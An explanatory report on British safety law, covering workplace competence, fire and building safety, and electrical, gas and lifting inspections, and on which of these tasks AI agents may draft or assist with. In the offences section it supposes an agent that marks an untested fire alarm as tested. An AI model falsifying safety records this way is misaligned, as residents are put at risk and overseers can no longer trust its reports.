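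The Commission calls legal personality for AI a "potentially radical" option and makes no recommendation. It suggests that personality could fill gaps where no human or company is liable for harm, and could encourage innovation by separating developers from some of their liability. AI systems might also have a reason to behave safely if they could be held liable. However, developers might use the systems as "liability shields", and the law would need a way for software to hold money to pay claims. Parliament would also have to decide which systems qualify. Theorists have proposed autonomy, awareness and intentionality as thresholds, and in July 2025 the Commission thought it unclear whether any system was advanced enough. Models have become much more capable since then, but greater capability does not in itself give them legal personality.

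Giving an AI system legal personality would change less in safety law than in many other fields. The employer would keep its own duties, and regulation 21 would still stop it from using a competent person's default as a defence. The system would also have to be competent. The Commission raises this problem by asking what standard of care should apply to a system that is better than a human professional in some respects and worse in others.

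### The textual reading

The law firm Ashfords argues in *AI and health and safety* (2023) that technology cannot replace a competent person's skills and experience, and "certainly cannot be a replacement for the person themselves". It accepts that a competent person may use technology, and that this may help show that they have the necessary knowledge. It cites HSE guidance that describes competence in terms of "thinking skills" and warns against a lack of "awareness" of hazards. Ashfords regards thinking and awareness as unique to humans, but admits that HSE was probably not writing with AI in mind.

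This admission weakens the argument from guidance, and guidance cannot change the meaning of a regulation anyway. Ashfords also relies on limits of AI that may not last, such as difficulty in adapting when the weather changes or a worker is tired. It also describes the test as one of skills, experience and knowledge, although under paragraph 5 knowledge can take the place of experience.

The regulation supports the textual reading better than the guidance does. The employer appoints and informs the competent person, who may or may not be in its employment. If it appoints several, it must arrange for them to co-operate. Taken alone, each provision could perhaps cover software, but together they describe a relationship between an employer and other people or firms. The statutory meaning of "person" also supports this reading.

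The best argument for allowing software to be appointed is that courts often apply old legislation to inventions its drafters never imagined. The European directive behind regulation 7 also lets an employer enlist competent outside "services", and an AI product is a service in the everyday sense. A court might accept this argument if requiring a human appointee defeated the purpose of the rule, but it is hard to see how it would. An employer can get the full benefit of a good agent by appointing someone competent to use it, so the requirement costs the employer a salary or a consultant's fee and does not deprive workers of any protection.

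### The functional reading

On the functional reading, competence depends on capability, so an agent that finds more defects than human inspectors should qualify. This view has some history. In 1987 an MP asked which categories of people the government treated as competent to examine machinery under the Factories Act 1961. The minister David Trippier replied in a written answer (Hansard, 1987) that there were no set categories, and that competence depended on the circumstances and was a matter for the courts. He said the general view was that the examiner needed enough practical and theoretical knowledge, and actual experience of the type of machine, to detect defects and assess their importance.

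In *Gibson v Skibs A/S Marina* (1966), a defective shackle in a ship's gear injured a stevedore at work. Independent contractors had examined the shackle, and one of the ship's officers had inspected it. Mr Justice Cantley had to consider what "inspected" and "competent person" meant in the Docks Regulations 1934. An officer's rank does not answer either question, so the court had to look at the inspection and the person who made it.

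HSE still uses almost the same test as the minister. Its page *Thorough examinations and inspections of lifting equipment* notes that the law does not define "competent person" in this context, and quotes a code of practice that requires the examiner to be able to detect defects or weaknesses and assess their importance. A supporter of AI can fairly say that the test describes an ability, and that if software has that ability, using a human inspector who misses more cracks than the software does makes the workplace more dangerous.

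All these tests, however, are for choosing among people. The minister was asked which categories of people were competent, and he answered that it depended on what they knew and could do. Software does not become eligible for appointment just by outperforming people on these tests.

Evidence that an agent outperforms people also tends to cover only part of the job. An agent may find more cracks in photographs than any inspector does, but still be unable to smell burning or notice that a worker has tied back a guard. How much a defect matters often depends on how people use the equipment, which the photographs may not show. A trial that measured only detection would not show whether the agent can assess a defect's importance, which is the other half of the minister's test.

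Despite these objections, an agent's performance still matters legally because it bears on what was reasonably practicable. AI already outperforms humans on some diagnostic tests, and the Law Commission asks whether a doctor could be in breach of duty for rejecting a system's correct recommendation. A safety adviser could face the same criticism after overruling an agent with a better record. The functional reading may therefore affect how a competent person ought to work, even though the textual reading is the stronger guide to who can be one.

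### The instrument test

An employer can check its own arrangement against the law by asking whether the competent person uses the agent as a tool, or whether the agent has become the only source of the judgement that the law requires from a person. No statute sets out this test, but it follows from regulation 7, which requires a competent person and does not restrict the tools that person uses. Specific rules can be stricter, as some are for fire and building work, and a US engineer in responsible charge has further obligations.

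Suppose a warehouse company with 60 staff has properly appointed a safety adviser. In the first arrangement, the adviser walks the aisles, talks to the drivers and dictates notes. The agent turns the notes into a draft risk assessment and suggests some hazards the adviser left out. The adviser rejects two of the suggestions, goes back to look at a third and signs the result. The adviser is using the agent as an instrument, even though the agent wrote nearly all the words and found a hazard the adviser had missed.

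The second arrangement is harder to judge. Cameras photograph the storage racking every night, and the agent grades 2,000 images. It marks 40 as showing damage, and the adviser examines those and decides which bays to empty. The agent alone decides that the other 1,960 pass, and nobody looks at them.

Competent people rely on readings they cannot check by eye, such as the pressure on a boiler gauge. They know what the gauge measures and that someone has calibrated it, and they decide what the reading means for the boiler. The adviser can use the agent in a similar way by deciding which kinds of damage it must look for, inspecting some of the bays it passed, and withdrawing it if it misses too much. The passes then depend on the adviser's own view that the method is good enough for this racking. Without those steps, the adviser's signature adds nothing to the 1,960 passes. Reading the agent's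 written reasons is not a substitute for looking at the racking because, as the Law Commission warns, a model's account of how it reached an answer is not necessarily reliable.

In the third arrangement, the adviser has left and the company has not replaced them. The agent now writes the risk assessments, approves them and closes the resulting actions, while the adviser's name remains on the safety policy. Because the agent is the only source of judgement, the company has no competent person and is breaching regulation 7. That is an offence even if every assessment is accurate and nobody has been hurt. On an American construction site, the same arrangement would also leave nobody with the authority to correct a hazard.

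The company could fix this by appointing a competent employee, an outside consultant or a supplier with competent staff. The agent could keep doing most of the same work, as long as whoever is appointed decides whether its assessments are right for that warehouse and can get them changed.

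## What an agent may do in fire and building safety

An AI agent in England may draft a fire risk assessment, plan the alarm tests and keep the safety records of a tower block. Fire safety law makes the responsible person answer for the result and mostly does not specify who or what does the work. Building control is stricter, because a registered building inspector, who has to be human, must assess the plans and inspect the construction.

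### Finding everyone who is responsible

The company with the six-storey block is its responsible person under Article 3 of *The Regulatory Reform (Fire Safety) Order 2005*. Article 5 extends the same duties to anyone else who has any control over the premises, for the matters within their control. A maintenance contract counts as control, as it does under section 4 of the 1974 Act, so the firm that services the alarm also has duties for it.

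If a shop occupies the ground floor, the shopkeeper is a second responsible person. Since October 2023, Article 22 has required each of them to take reasonably practicable steps to find the other. They must exchange names and addresses, and each must record which part of the building it considers itself responsible for.

An agent can do most of this by reading the leases and maintenance contracts, listing who controls what, and writing to everyone. The list does not determine who is responsible, because the duty falls on whoever actually controls each part of the premises. A landlord who controls the bin store remains responsible for it even if the agent has assigned it to the shop.

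### The fire risk assessment

Under Article 9, the responsible person must make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risks from fire to identify the precautions the building needs. They must record the findings, the planned measures and any group of people especially at risk. They must also review the assessment regularly, not only after a significant change.

The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government confirms in its consultation paper *Fire risk assessors profession* (2026) that responsible persons in England may still do all of this themselves. The government publishes guidance to help them, but advises anyone who cannot apply it to consult a competent person. It also warns that more complex premises will probably need someone with comprehensive training or experience in fire risk assessment.

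Article 9 does not prevent a responsible person from using an agent. The owner of a small shop could walk round with a phone, answer the agent's questions about heaters and exits, and receive a draft assessment. If the owner then corrects the draft and decides on the precautions, the owner has made the assessment. Fire services also offer software to small businesses. London Fire Brigade's *Brigade launches UK-first Business Safety Checker to help protect businesses from fire* (2026) describes a free online tool, launched that November, that gives small and medium-sized firms tailored advice.

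Relying on a draft is riskier for a landlord that cannot judge it. Suppose the company with the six-storey block uploads its floor plans, alarm records and 200 photographs, and the agent returns a long, well-written assessment. The agent may have missed hazards nobody photographed, such as e-bikes left under the stairs every evening or a gap around a pipe above the ceiling tiles. It may not know that a tenant on the fifth floor now uses a wheelchair. If the company could not have applied the guidance by itself, it probably cannot spot these omissions. It should ask a competent person to visit the building and check the draft.

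MHCLG thinks that fire risk assessors are unlikely to be competent to assess external wall construction, or to carry out intrusive surveys of a building's structure, unless they also have fire engineering qualifications. An agent that gives an opinion on cladding from photographs is therefore attempting work that most human assessors should decline.

Agents are probably more useful for reviews. An agent can notice that a contractor has replaced the heating system, or that false alarms have doubled since the spring, and prompt the company to review the assessment.

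In a building with two or more homes, Article 21A requires the responsible person to tell residents the identity of anyone it appointed to help make or review the assessment. A landlord who had an AI agent write the whole assessment, and appointed no person or firm to help, has no name to give them.

### Maintenance and testing

Article 17 requires the responsible person to have a suitable system of maintenance and to keep fire equipment in efficient working order and good repair. The Order sets no timetable for alarm tests. The weekly test comes from a British Standard, BS 5839-1.

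An agent can run much of the maintenance system for a fire alarm. It can schedule the tests, rotate the call points so that a different one is tested each week, monitor the panel for faults and follow up with the alarm contractor. A complete log would be good evidence that the company has a system, but the alarm must also work. Checking that it does usually requires somebody to press a call point and somebody to listen, as on the building site with the silent sounder.

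Some newer alarm systems can test their own devices, and an agent could run those tests without anyone present. Article 17 doesn't require a human tester, but the company would need evidence that the self-test finds the failures a person walking the floors would find, including a sounder that works but is too quiet to wake anyone behind a closed bedroom door.

Fire doors come under Article 17 as well as regulation 10 of the 2022 Regulations. In England, the Order has expressly covered the doors between flats and common parts since May 2022. Once the company learns that a self-closer is broken, it must get the door repaired so far as that is within its control. An agent can order the repair within minutes once someone has tested the door and found the fault.

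Using an agent can also create a duty to train staff. Under Article 21, an employer must give employees fire safety training when new technology or a new system of work exposes them to new or increased risks. A caretaker who used to check the whole building but now responds only to the agent's alerts may need to learn what the agent cannot detect.

Under Article 23, employees such as the caretaker must also report serious dangers and any shortcomings in fire protection that someone with their training would recognise. An employer that replaces the caretaker's rounds with cameras loses a person who is legally required to report these problems.

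### Competent assistance

Article 18 requires the responsible person to appoint one or more competent persons to assist with fire precautions. Its wording closely follows regulation 7 of the 1999 Regulations, so an AI agent probably cannot be the appointee either. But Article 18 applies to responsible persons generally, so a landlord company needs a competent person even if it has no employees.

The appointee's job is to help with "preventive and protective measures", which the Order defines as the measures the responsible person has identified through a risk assessment. On a literal reading, someone who only helps to write the assessment falls outside Article 18 and its test of competence. A provision in section 156 of the Building Safety Act 2022 would close this gap by barring a responsible person from appointing anyone to assist with the assessment unless that person is competent, but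 ministers had not brought it into force by June 2026.

A landlord who adopts an assessment written by an agent does not currently break any express rule about the writer's competence. The assessment must still be suitable and sufficient, and the landlord needs a competent person for what comes next, such as deciding how to protect the only staircase while builders work on it.

The Order also requires people on site. Where necessary, the responsible person must nominate competent persons to carry out firefighting measures under Article 13 and enough competent persons to carry out an evacuation under Article 15. An agent can message every resident in a few seconds, but it cannot physically help them leave the building.

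### Offences and defences

Breaching these duties is an offence under Article 32 of the Order if the breach puts someone at risk of death or serious injury in a fire. The maximum penalty in the Crown Court is an unlimited fine, two years in prison for an individual, or both.

Article 33 of the Order provides a general due-diligence defence, which is not available under sections 2 and 3 of the 1974 Act. A landlord charged over missed fire door checks can use it, but an employer charged with failing to take fire precautions for its own employees must instead prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

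Article 32(11) restricts the defence much as the 1999 Regulations do for hazardous substances. An employer cannot blame an employee or an appointed competent person, but the wording does not cover software or ordinary suppliers. Oddly, this means a company cannot cite its AI supplier's mistakes as part of its defence if it has appointed the supplier as its competent person, but may do so if it has only bought the product.

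This is a poor reason not to appoint the supplier. The company would still have to appoint somebody else, and it would struggle to prove due diligence if nobody competent had looked at the agent's work.

Article 32(2) makes it a separate offence to make an entry in a required record knowing that it is false in a material particular. An agent that marks an untested alarm as tested probably cannot commit this offence, because it is not a legal person. But if a manager knows that the agent does this and leaves it running, a prosecutor could argue that the manager made the entries through the agent. Article 32(2) also covers anyone who recklessly gives false information in answer to an inspector's inquiry. A manager who hands over the agent's log without caring whether it is true could therefore commit an offence without knowing that any entry is false.

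### The assessor at Grenfell Tower

The fire at Grenfell Tower in west London killed 72 people in June 2017. The Kensington and Chelsea Tenant Management Organisation, which managed the building, had appointed a fire risk assessor who misrepresented his experience and invented some of his qualifications. According to MHCLG, the public inquiry found in 2024 that he was ill-qualified to assess a building of that size and complexity, let alone everything the organisation managed.

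His assessments failed to identify critical hazards, and he did not check that anyone had dealt with the risks already found. The London Fire Brigade raised concerns about his competence, but the organisation kept relying on him uncritically and had no arrangements for assessing the quality of his work. The inquiry concluded that this had made the danger more acute.

A landlord who buys an AI agent could easily repeat these mistakes. A vendor's claims about its product need checking as much as an assessor's CV does. The landlord can ask which buildings the vendor tested the agent on, who judged the results and what the agent missed. The landlord can also pay an experienced assessor to visit a few of its buildings and compare the findings with the agent's.

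An agent might follow up earlier findings better than the Grenfell assessor did, since it can keep every unfinished job on its list for years. But if it closes a job whenever a contractor reports the work complete, it has not verified the work either. Better software would also have made little difference to an organisation that disregarded a warning from the fire brigade.

### Plans to regulate assessors

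The government accepted the Grenfell inquiry's recommendation to make accreditation mandatory for fire risk assessors, and MHCLG consulted on the details between March and June 2026. It pointed to a 2023 survey of 1,272 assessors, in which 46% of respondents belonged to a certification or registration scheme and half had done no formal refresher training. MHCLG warns that the results may not be representative. They also don't measure the quality of the assessments.

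Dame Judith Hackitt's 2018 review of building safety, also cited in the consultation, found that assessments were often "little more than a 'tick box' exercise". An agent could make this worse, because it can complete a tick-box form for every building in a portfolio overnight.

The government planned to respond to the consultation between October and December 2026, according to the UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026). It remained committed to legislation requiring an accredited certification body to verify each assessor's competence independently. In late November, the UK government's consultation page, *Fire risk assessors profession*, still listed the replies as under analysis. None of the 86 consultation questions mentions AI, so the likely effects on AI-produced assessments have to be inferred from the consultation's options.

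MHCLG proposes to define in law the assessor's role and the kinds of help that count as part of it. In its glossary, the term can refer to anyone who assists with the Article 9 duty. Under such a broad definition, a software company that sold finished assessments would probably count as an assessor and need certification. If the law protected only the job title, the company could sell the same document under a different name without certification.

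The consultation also asks whether to certify individual assessors, the firms that employ them, or both:

- If every individual needs a certificate, a landlord who buys an AI-produced assessment should be able to find a certified human behind it. That person could lose their registration for approving bad work.
- If only firms need one, a firm might employ a handful of assessors and leave most of the work to an agent. The certification body would then have to know how to test the agent. BS 8674, the British Standard for assessors' competence published in 2025, would be of limited use because it covers individual people.
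- Certifying both would cost more but would deal with a weakness in each of the other options, since a competent assessor may sign off the output of an agent that the firm has never tested properly.

Another option is to let only regulated professionals assess premises with a high potential risk to life. MHCLG thinks this restriction, if adopted, should cover at least higher-risk residential buildings. The company could then continue to assess its six-storey block with an agent's help. If it bought a ten-storey block, a regulated professional would have to assess it, and the agent could only assist that person.

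Such a restriction might increase the use of agents in other buildings. Around three million buildings need a fire risk assessment, and only 34% of the surveyed assessors worked on buildings above 18 metres. If the new rules drew more assessors towards tall buildings, the owners of ordinary shops and offices might find it harder to hire an assessor. MHCLG asks responsible persons whether they would then do the assessment themselves, and many would presumably turn to software.

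MHCLG also favours a compulsory code of conduct, partly because some assessors could profit from the work they recommend. The same conflict of interest arises if an agent finds a defect and sends the repair to its supplier's contractors. A code that bound only individual assessors might not apply to the supplier.

### The accountable person's duties

A higher-risk residential building has an accountable person as well as a responsible person. Article 22B of the Order requires the responsible person to identify any separate accountable persons and co-operate with them. Under Part 4 of the Building Safety Act 2022, each accountable person must assess the risks of fire spread and structural failure in its part of the building. It must then take all reasonable steps to prevent either from happening and to limit the harm if one does.

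When a building has several accountable persons, the one responsible for its structure and exterior is the principal accountable person. It must register the building and prepare a safety case report, which sets out the risks and the steps taken to manage them. It must also involve residents in safety decisions and run a system for reporting serious safety incidents. An accountable person commits an offence if it breaches its duties without reasonable excuse and so puts people at significant risk of death or serious injury.

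The original Bill would also have required the principal accountable person to appoint a building safety manager, but Parliament dropped this post before the Act passed. Accountable persons therefore have considerable freedom in organising the work, and can give much of it to an agent. An agent could compare drawings with contractors' invoices to find a service shaft that somebody altered without updating the records, or notice that residents on three floors have complained about the same smoke vent.

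An agent can also draft the safety case report, but somebody has to decide whether the evidence supports its conclusions. Suppose the agent cites a 2019 survey as proof that the fire barriers behind the cladding are complete. An engineer who reads the draft may ask whether contractors damaged the barriers when they replaced the windows in 2022, and have part of the wall opened up to find out. The principal accountable person has to defend the report to the regulator, and so needs someone who can ask questions like this.

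### Can software show the right behaviours?

Since October 2023, the Building Regulations 2010 have required anyone who designs or carries out building work in England to be competent. Individuals must have the necessary skills, knowledge, experience and behaviours, and companies must have "organisational capability", which broadly means the policies, systems and resources to make sure their people do the work properly.

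The principal designer plans and co-ordinates the design work so that the finished building will comply with the regulations, and the principal contractor does the same for the construction work. A company that takes on either role must designate an individual to manage it.

Skills and knowledge are fairly easy to test in software. "Behaviours" is a more unusual word in a legal test. MHCLG uses the same four-part formula for fire risk assessors. It explains that people affected by their work have a right to expect professional behaviour and to be confident that the assessor is working in the interest of public safety.

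Software can arguably meet this standard, because a buyer can observe how it behaves. A design firm could ask an agent 500 times to leave out a fire barrier because the client is in a hurry, and count how often it refuses. Few employers test human designers this thoroughly, and an interview is a poor way to find out whether someone will stand up to a client.

However, the result may not last, because a supplier can change the agent's behaviour with an update and the firm may not notice until the next set of tests. Professional codes also rely on sanctions. A designer who gives way to a client may lose their registration and income, which an agent does not have.

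The wording of the regulations is probably decisive in any case, because behaviours are part of the test for individuals and an agent is not an individual. Its test results would count as evidence of the firm's organisational capability, as good checking procedures would. A firm could therefore support its claim to be competent by showing that its agent reliably refuses unsafe requests, but it would still need competent people to do the design work and manage the role.

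In November 2026, the Chartered Institution of Building Services Engineers published a position statement on the opportunities, risks and safeguards of AI (Traviss, 2026, *CIBSE publishes position statement on responsible AI in building engineering*).

Future rules may require more personal commitments. The Grenfell inquiry recommended that a senior manager of the principal designer state, in each application to build or refurbish a higher-risk building, that the firm has taken all reasonable steps to make the design safe. It also recommended that a director or senior manager of the principal contractor give a personal undertaking. In September 2026, the UK government was still considering how to implement both. Neither would prevent a firm from using an agent to prepare the application, but the manager would want to know how far to trust the agent's work before signing.

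### Plan checks and registered building inspectors

Building control bodies check whether plans and building work comply with the Building Regulations. The 2022 Act amended the Building Act 1984 so that a building control body in England must use a registered building inspector to assess plans and inspect work. The body must also obtain and consider an inspector's advice before certain decisions, such as approving an application or issuing a completion certificate. Only individuals can join the register of inspectors, and their registration limits the kinds of building they may work on.

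An agent can still help the inspector, for example by comparing 300 drawings with the fire safety guidance, listing the doors with no fire rating and pointing out that two drawings show different widths for the same staircase. The inspector has to decide whether each point matters and look for problems the agent did not raise, because forwarding the agent's list without examining the plans does not count as assessing them.

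The Building Safety Regulator, which left HSE in January 2026 to become a separate public body, is the building control body for higher-risk buildings. Developers need its approval at "gateway 2" before they start construction. The regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026) reports that it made 403 building control decisions in the twelve weeks to 1 November 2026 and approved 92% of gateway 2 applications.

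Specification Online's *BSR sees record year-end Gateway 2 determinations* (2026) describes the regulator's Innovation Unit, which handles new-build applications, as a group of registered building inspectors, technical engineers and regulatory leads. The unit was then handling 102 applications for 24,624 homes. It is unclear whether the regulator uses AI in any of this work. If it does, it still needs registered inspectors, because the rules on using them apply to the regulator as well as to local councils.

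MHCLG, the ministry that sponsors the regulator, planned to use an AI tool called Consult AI for a less sensitive task, analysing the replies to its consultation on fire risk assessors. The tool suggests themes, a policy team reviews and agrees them, and the tool then sorts the replies under the agreed themes.

### Who acts, who assists and who signs

The table applies these rules to five common tasks in England.

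| Task | Who must act | How an agent may assist | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire alarm test | The responsible person, usually through someone who presses the call point and listens for the sounders | Schedule the test, monitor the panel and file the result | The Order prescribes no signature, but the log should name the tester |
| Fire door check | The responsible person, through someone with suitable instruction who tests the self-closer | Book the rounds, message residents and organise the records | Regulation 10 prescribes no signature, but whoever tested the door should confirm the result |
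| Fire risk assessment | The responsible person, alone or with an assessor's help | Gather records, draft the assessment and prompt reviews | The Order prescribes no signature, but the responsible person must record the findings, and an outside assessor normally signs the report |
| Safety case report | The principal accountable person | Collect evidence, find gaps in the records and draft the report | The principal accountable person approves the report and answers to the regulator for it |
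| Plan check | A registered building inspector, working for the building control body | Compare drawings with the guidance and list possible problems | The building control body issues the decision after considering the inspector's advice |

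## Who must inspect and sign for electrical, gas and lifting equipment

An AI agent can analyse readings and draft reports for most equipment inspections in Great Britain, but a person must still carry out the inspection and sign for it. Equipment rules are usually more specific than general safety law about who that person must be. Some require only a safe result, many require a competent person, and gas law requires someone from an approved register.

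### Electrical work in the workplace

Regulation 4 of *The Electricity at Work Regulations 1989* requires electrical systems to be built and maintained so as to prevent danger, so far as is reasonably practicable, but does not specify who maintains them. An employer could have an AI agent monitor the temperature of its switchboards and call an electrician when a connection starts to overheat.

Under Regulation 16 of the same Regulations, if a job needs technical knowledge or experience to prevent danger or injury, the person doing it must have that knowledge or experience or be suitably supervised. NICEIC, which certifies electrical contractors, explains that some duties in the Regulations are "absolute" and others apply only so far as is reasonably practicable. Regulation 16 does not contain the words "reasonably practicable", so an employer cannot use them to excuse sending an untrained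 person.

Suppose a caretaker with no electrical training opens a distribution board while an agent, watching through a phone camera, explains which screws to loosen. The agent may know the wiring rules, but regulation 16 depends on what the caretaker knows. The regulation does not expressly require a human supervisor, so the employer could argue that the agent is supervising. But supervision near live parts must surely include noticing a hand in the wrong place and stopping it in time, and an agent with a partial view of the board and no way to cut the power can't do that. An electrician could use the same agent lawfully because they already have the necessary knowledge.

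The American rules would rule out the caretaker more clearly. Under 29 CFR 1910.334, a federal workplace regulation, only a "qualified person" may test electrical circuits or equipment. The definition in 29 CFR 1910.399 requires training and demonstrated skills and knowledge, including knowledge of the hazards. It does not require a degree or professional standing, unlike the usual route to being "qualified" on a construction site. A worker may be qualified for one type of equipment but not another. Trainees count as qualified for tasks they have shown they can do safely, but only under the direct supervision of a qualified person.

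### The electrical report on a rented home

*The Electrical Safety Standards in the Private Rented Sector (England) Regulations 2020* require landlords to have a "qualified person" inspect and test the electrical installation at least every five years, or sooner if the last report requires it. A qualified person is someone competent to do the inspection, the testing and any remedial work to the required standard. There is no compulsory register, so the landlord has to judge whether the person is competent.

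The rule now covers social housing too, and has been fully in force there since 1 May 2026. Social landlords had until the end of October 2026 to complete the first inspections for tenancies granted before December 2025. This deadline gave landlords with thousands of homes a strong reason to look for software that would speed up the work.

Much of the work has to be done by hand, with instruments. For the usual document, an electrical installation condition report, somebody has to isolate circuits, take the cover off the fuse box and look for burnt or loose connections. They also connect a meter to test whether the earth wires are continuous and the insulation is sound, and measure how quickly the safety switch cuts the power after a fault.

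Once the readings exist, an agent could compare each one with the limit in the wiring standard, point out any circuit with no result, draft the report and suggest a code for each defect. Inspectors use C1 for a danger already present, C2 for a potential danger, C3 for a recommended improvement and FI for something that needs further investigation.

These codes have legal consequences, because if the report requires remedial or investigative work, the landlord must have a qualified person do it within 28 days, or within any shorter period set in the report. If an agent gives a cracked socket C3 when it should be C2, that deadline may no longer apply. A photograph may not show whether the crack exposes a live part, but the inspector who took the socket off the wall will know.

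The landlord must obtain the report "from the person conducting that inspection and test". An inspector may let an agent write the first draft. But if software issues the report from uploaded readings without the inspector adopting it, the report does not meet this requirement. The inspector should therefore confirm every code before issuing the report.

Social landlords must also have a qualified person check the electrical appliances they provide, such as cookers. The check can be a visual inspection, a test or both, and the qualified person decides which is necessary. An agent could help most with the visual inspection, by comparing photographs of plugs and cables with earlier ones, but whoever conducted the check must provide the record.

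### Gas checks in rented homes

Gas work is the clearest case of a task that software may not do, because of the Gas Safe Register. Regulation 3 of *The Gas Safety (Installation and Use) Regulations 1998* requires self-employed fitters and businesses that employ fitters to register, with small exceptions such as replacing the hose on a portable heater.

Even if a software firm joined the register as an employer, its agent could not do the landlord's annual check, because an agent is neither an employee nor an individual. Regulation 36 requires a member of the register, or a member's employee, to carry out the check. The record must include the name and signature of "the individual carrying out the check", along with the registration number of that individual or their employer.

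The check is also physical, and must cover the flue, the air supply, the operating pressure or heat input, and whether the appliance works safely. Registered Gas Engineer's *Landlords’ gas safety checks and records* lists a visual inspection of the installation as part of the minimum work.

A landlord also cannot meet the duty in regulation 36 by having an AI agent guide the tenant through a boiler check on a video call. Under the regulation, nothing a tenant does to check or maintain the landlord's appliances counts towards that duty.

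An agent can still help with the landlord's separate duty to keep gas appliances and flues in a safe condition throughout the year, by reading a boiler's fault codes and calling a registered engineer. It can also file the check records, but it needs the right rule for how long to keep them. HSE's *Gas safety* tells landlords to keep a record for two years, whereas the Regulations now require them to keep it until two further checks have taken place. If the second of those checks is late, an agent that deletes records after exactly two years will delete one too soon.

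### Lifts and pressure systems

The *Lifting Operations and Lifting Equipment Regulations 1998* (LOLER) require a competent person to carry out a "thorough examination" of lifts, cranes, hoists and similar work equipment. There is no approved register of competent persons. According to HSE, the extent of the examination depends on the competent person's professional judgement. It may involve measuring wear, trying out the controls or dismantling parts.

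The examiner's opinion triggers legal duties. If the examiner thinks that a defect is or could become a danger to people, they must notify the employer at once. The employer must then keep the equipment out of use until it is repaired, unless the report allows time for the repair. If the examiner sees an existing or imminent risk of serious injury, they must also send a copy of the report to the enforcing authority. An agent's alert does not trigger these duties, although an employer who ignored one would still be answerable under its general duties.

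The report must give the name, address and qualifications of the person who made it. The examiner can sign it, or have someone authenticate it on their behalf "by signature or equally secure means". An inspection firm could therefore use software to apply the examiner's electronic signature once the examiner has approved the report. An AI agent could not be the author because it has no qualifications to list.

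Boilers, compressed-air systems and other pressure equipment come under *The Pressure Systems Safety Regulations 2000*. The user of an installed system may not operate it without a written scheme of examination that a competent person has drawn up or certified as suitable. The scheme states which parts need examining, how, and how often. It must include every protective device, such as a safety valve, and any vessel or pipework where a defect could be dangerous.

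The law defines an examination as a "careful and critical scrutiny" of the system, in or out of service, using suitable techniques, which allows some use of technology. The examiner must assess the system's actual condition and whether it will remain safe until the next examination. An agent could be particularly useful for the second assessment, for example by using several years of thickness readings to estimate when corrosion will make a vessel wall too thin. The competent person must still judge whether the estimate is sound, then sign the written report or add their name to it. The report must normally reach the user within 28 days.

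### Could the maintenance contractor's agent be independent?

In a leaflet for lift owners, HSE (2019) says the examiner should be independent and impartial enough to assess the lift objectively. It advises against using the person who does the routine maintenance, because they would be assessing their own work. Some landlords make this advice firm policy, as the housing association Housing 21 does in *Group Lifts Lifting Equipment Policy 2025*.

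The text of LOLER does not mention independence. That expectation comes from HSE's code of practice and guidance. Offshore law explicitly requires a "competent and independent person" to examine certain fire and emergency equipment, according to HSE's *Safety critical elements good repair and condition*.

The examiner does not have to work for a different company. Operations Engineer's *I am independent* says the LOLER code does not necessarily rule out an employee of the maintenance company. LEEA, a trade association for the lifting equipment industry, thinks the answer depends on the complexity of the examination. It sees little difficulty in someone checking a mechanically assembled chain sling after a minor repair, and contrasts this with examining a hoist. For pressure systems, HSE's *Pressure Systems Safety Regulations 2000 (PSSR)* says an in-house examiner should be independent of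 the people who operate the equipment and have enough authority to stop its use.

Operations Engineer raises the concern that maintainers will not report urgent defects for fear of revealing poor maintenance. A contractor that controls its agent's settings has the same motive. A contractor with a bonus for keeping the lift running has a reason to set a high threshold for brake-wear warnings, while one that charges for each repair has a reason to set a low one. The agent may also rely on the technicians' own service notes, including any mistakes in them.

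As long as the contractor controls the settings and the data, its agent is not independent in the sense HSE's guidance intends, but it can still provide evidence to an independent examiner. HSE already tells lift owners to give the examiner the maintenance records, and sensor data can go with them. The owner's contract should let the examiner see the original readings as well as the agent's summary, along with a record of who changed the warning thresholds and when. Buying the agent from a different supplier would reduce the conflict of interest, but the examination would still need a competent person.

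### What continuous sensors change

Sensor readings can justify changing the interval between inspections only if the rule lets someone set a different one. LOLER has default intervals of six or twelve months, but it allows a competent person to draw up an examination scheme with different intervals. HSE says the scheme should identify the parts to be examined, the methods and the intervals, and that the person who writes it need not be the one who examines the equipment. A competent person could therefore use a year of brake-wear readings to set a longer or shorter interval for the brake, while keeping the other parts at six months.

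The pressure rules have no default interval, so the interval always comes from the written scheme. A competent person must review the scheme at appropriate intervals, and sensor data may be a good reason to change it. A user who only needs a little more time can agree one postponement in writing with the competent person who made the last report. The delay must not cause danger, and the user must notify the enforcing authority before the original date. An agent can supply evidence for the postponement but can't agree to it.

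| Equipment | Normal maximum interval | Can sensor data support a longer one? |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical installation in a rented home (England) | Five years | No; the last report can only bring the date forward |
| Gas appliance or flue in a rented home (Great Britain) | Twelve months, with limited flexibility to align dates | No |
| Lifting equipment for people, and accessories such as slings (Great Britain) | Six months | Yes, through a competent person's examination scheme |
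| Other lifting equipment (Great Britain) | Twelve months | Yes, through a competent person's examination scheme |
| Pressure system (Great Britain) | Set by the written scheme | Yes, if a competent person finds the new interval suitable |

Even LOLER sets one inspection interval that a scheme cannot change. Where the site makes it impossible to fit the usual devices that stop a carrier with people in it from falling, a competent person must inspect the rope or chain every working day, even if a camera photographs the rope every minute.

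Regulators have been reluctant to relax these rules. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Lift and Escalator Industry Association (LEIA, 2020) told lift owners that thorough examination was still legally required, although HSE was taking a pragmatic approach to enforcement.

HSE began reviewing the lifting and pressure rules in October 2025. Law firm Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* reported that HSE wanted to know whether requirements lagged behind current practice on matters such as inspection intervals and digital monitoring. HSE announced the results on 29 September 2026 in *Lifting Operations and Lifting Equipment Regulation (LOLER) Call for Evidence (CfE)* and *Pressure Safety Systems Regulations (PSSR) Call for Evidence (CfE)*. HSE had not received enough evidence that changing the law would reduce burdens without undermining safety, or that the benefits would outweigh the disruption.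 It plans to update its guidance instead.

Before extending an inspection interval, the competent person also has to check which parts the sensors actually test. A lift's overspeed governor, which triggers the emergency brake if the car descends too fast, does almost nothing in normal service. Readings from a million ordinary journeys may show that the motor and doors are working properly, but they give little evidence of whether the governor would work. The same is true of a boiler's safety valve that has never had to open.

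### A monitored lift in an office

A hypothetical company occupies an office and controls the passenger lift its staff use every day. The maintenance contractor fits sensors to the motor, brake and doors, and supplies an agent that reads the data and books technicians. The agent detects that the third-floor doors are closing more slowly, and a technician adjusts them before they fail. This helps the company meet its duty to maintain the lift.

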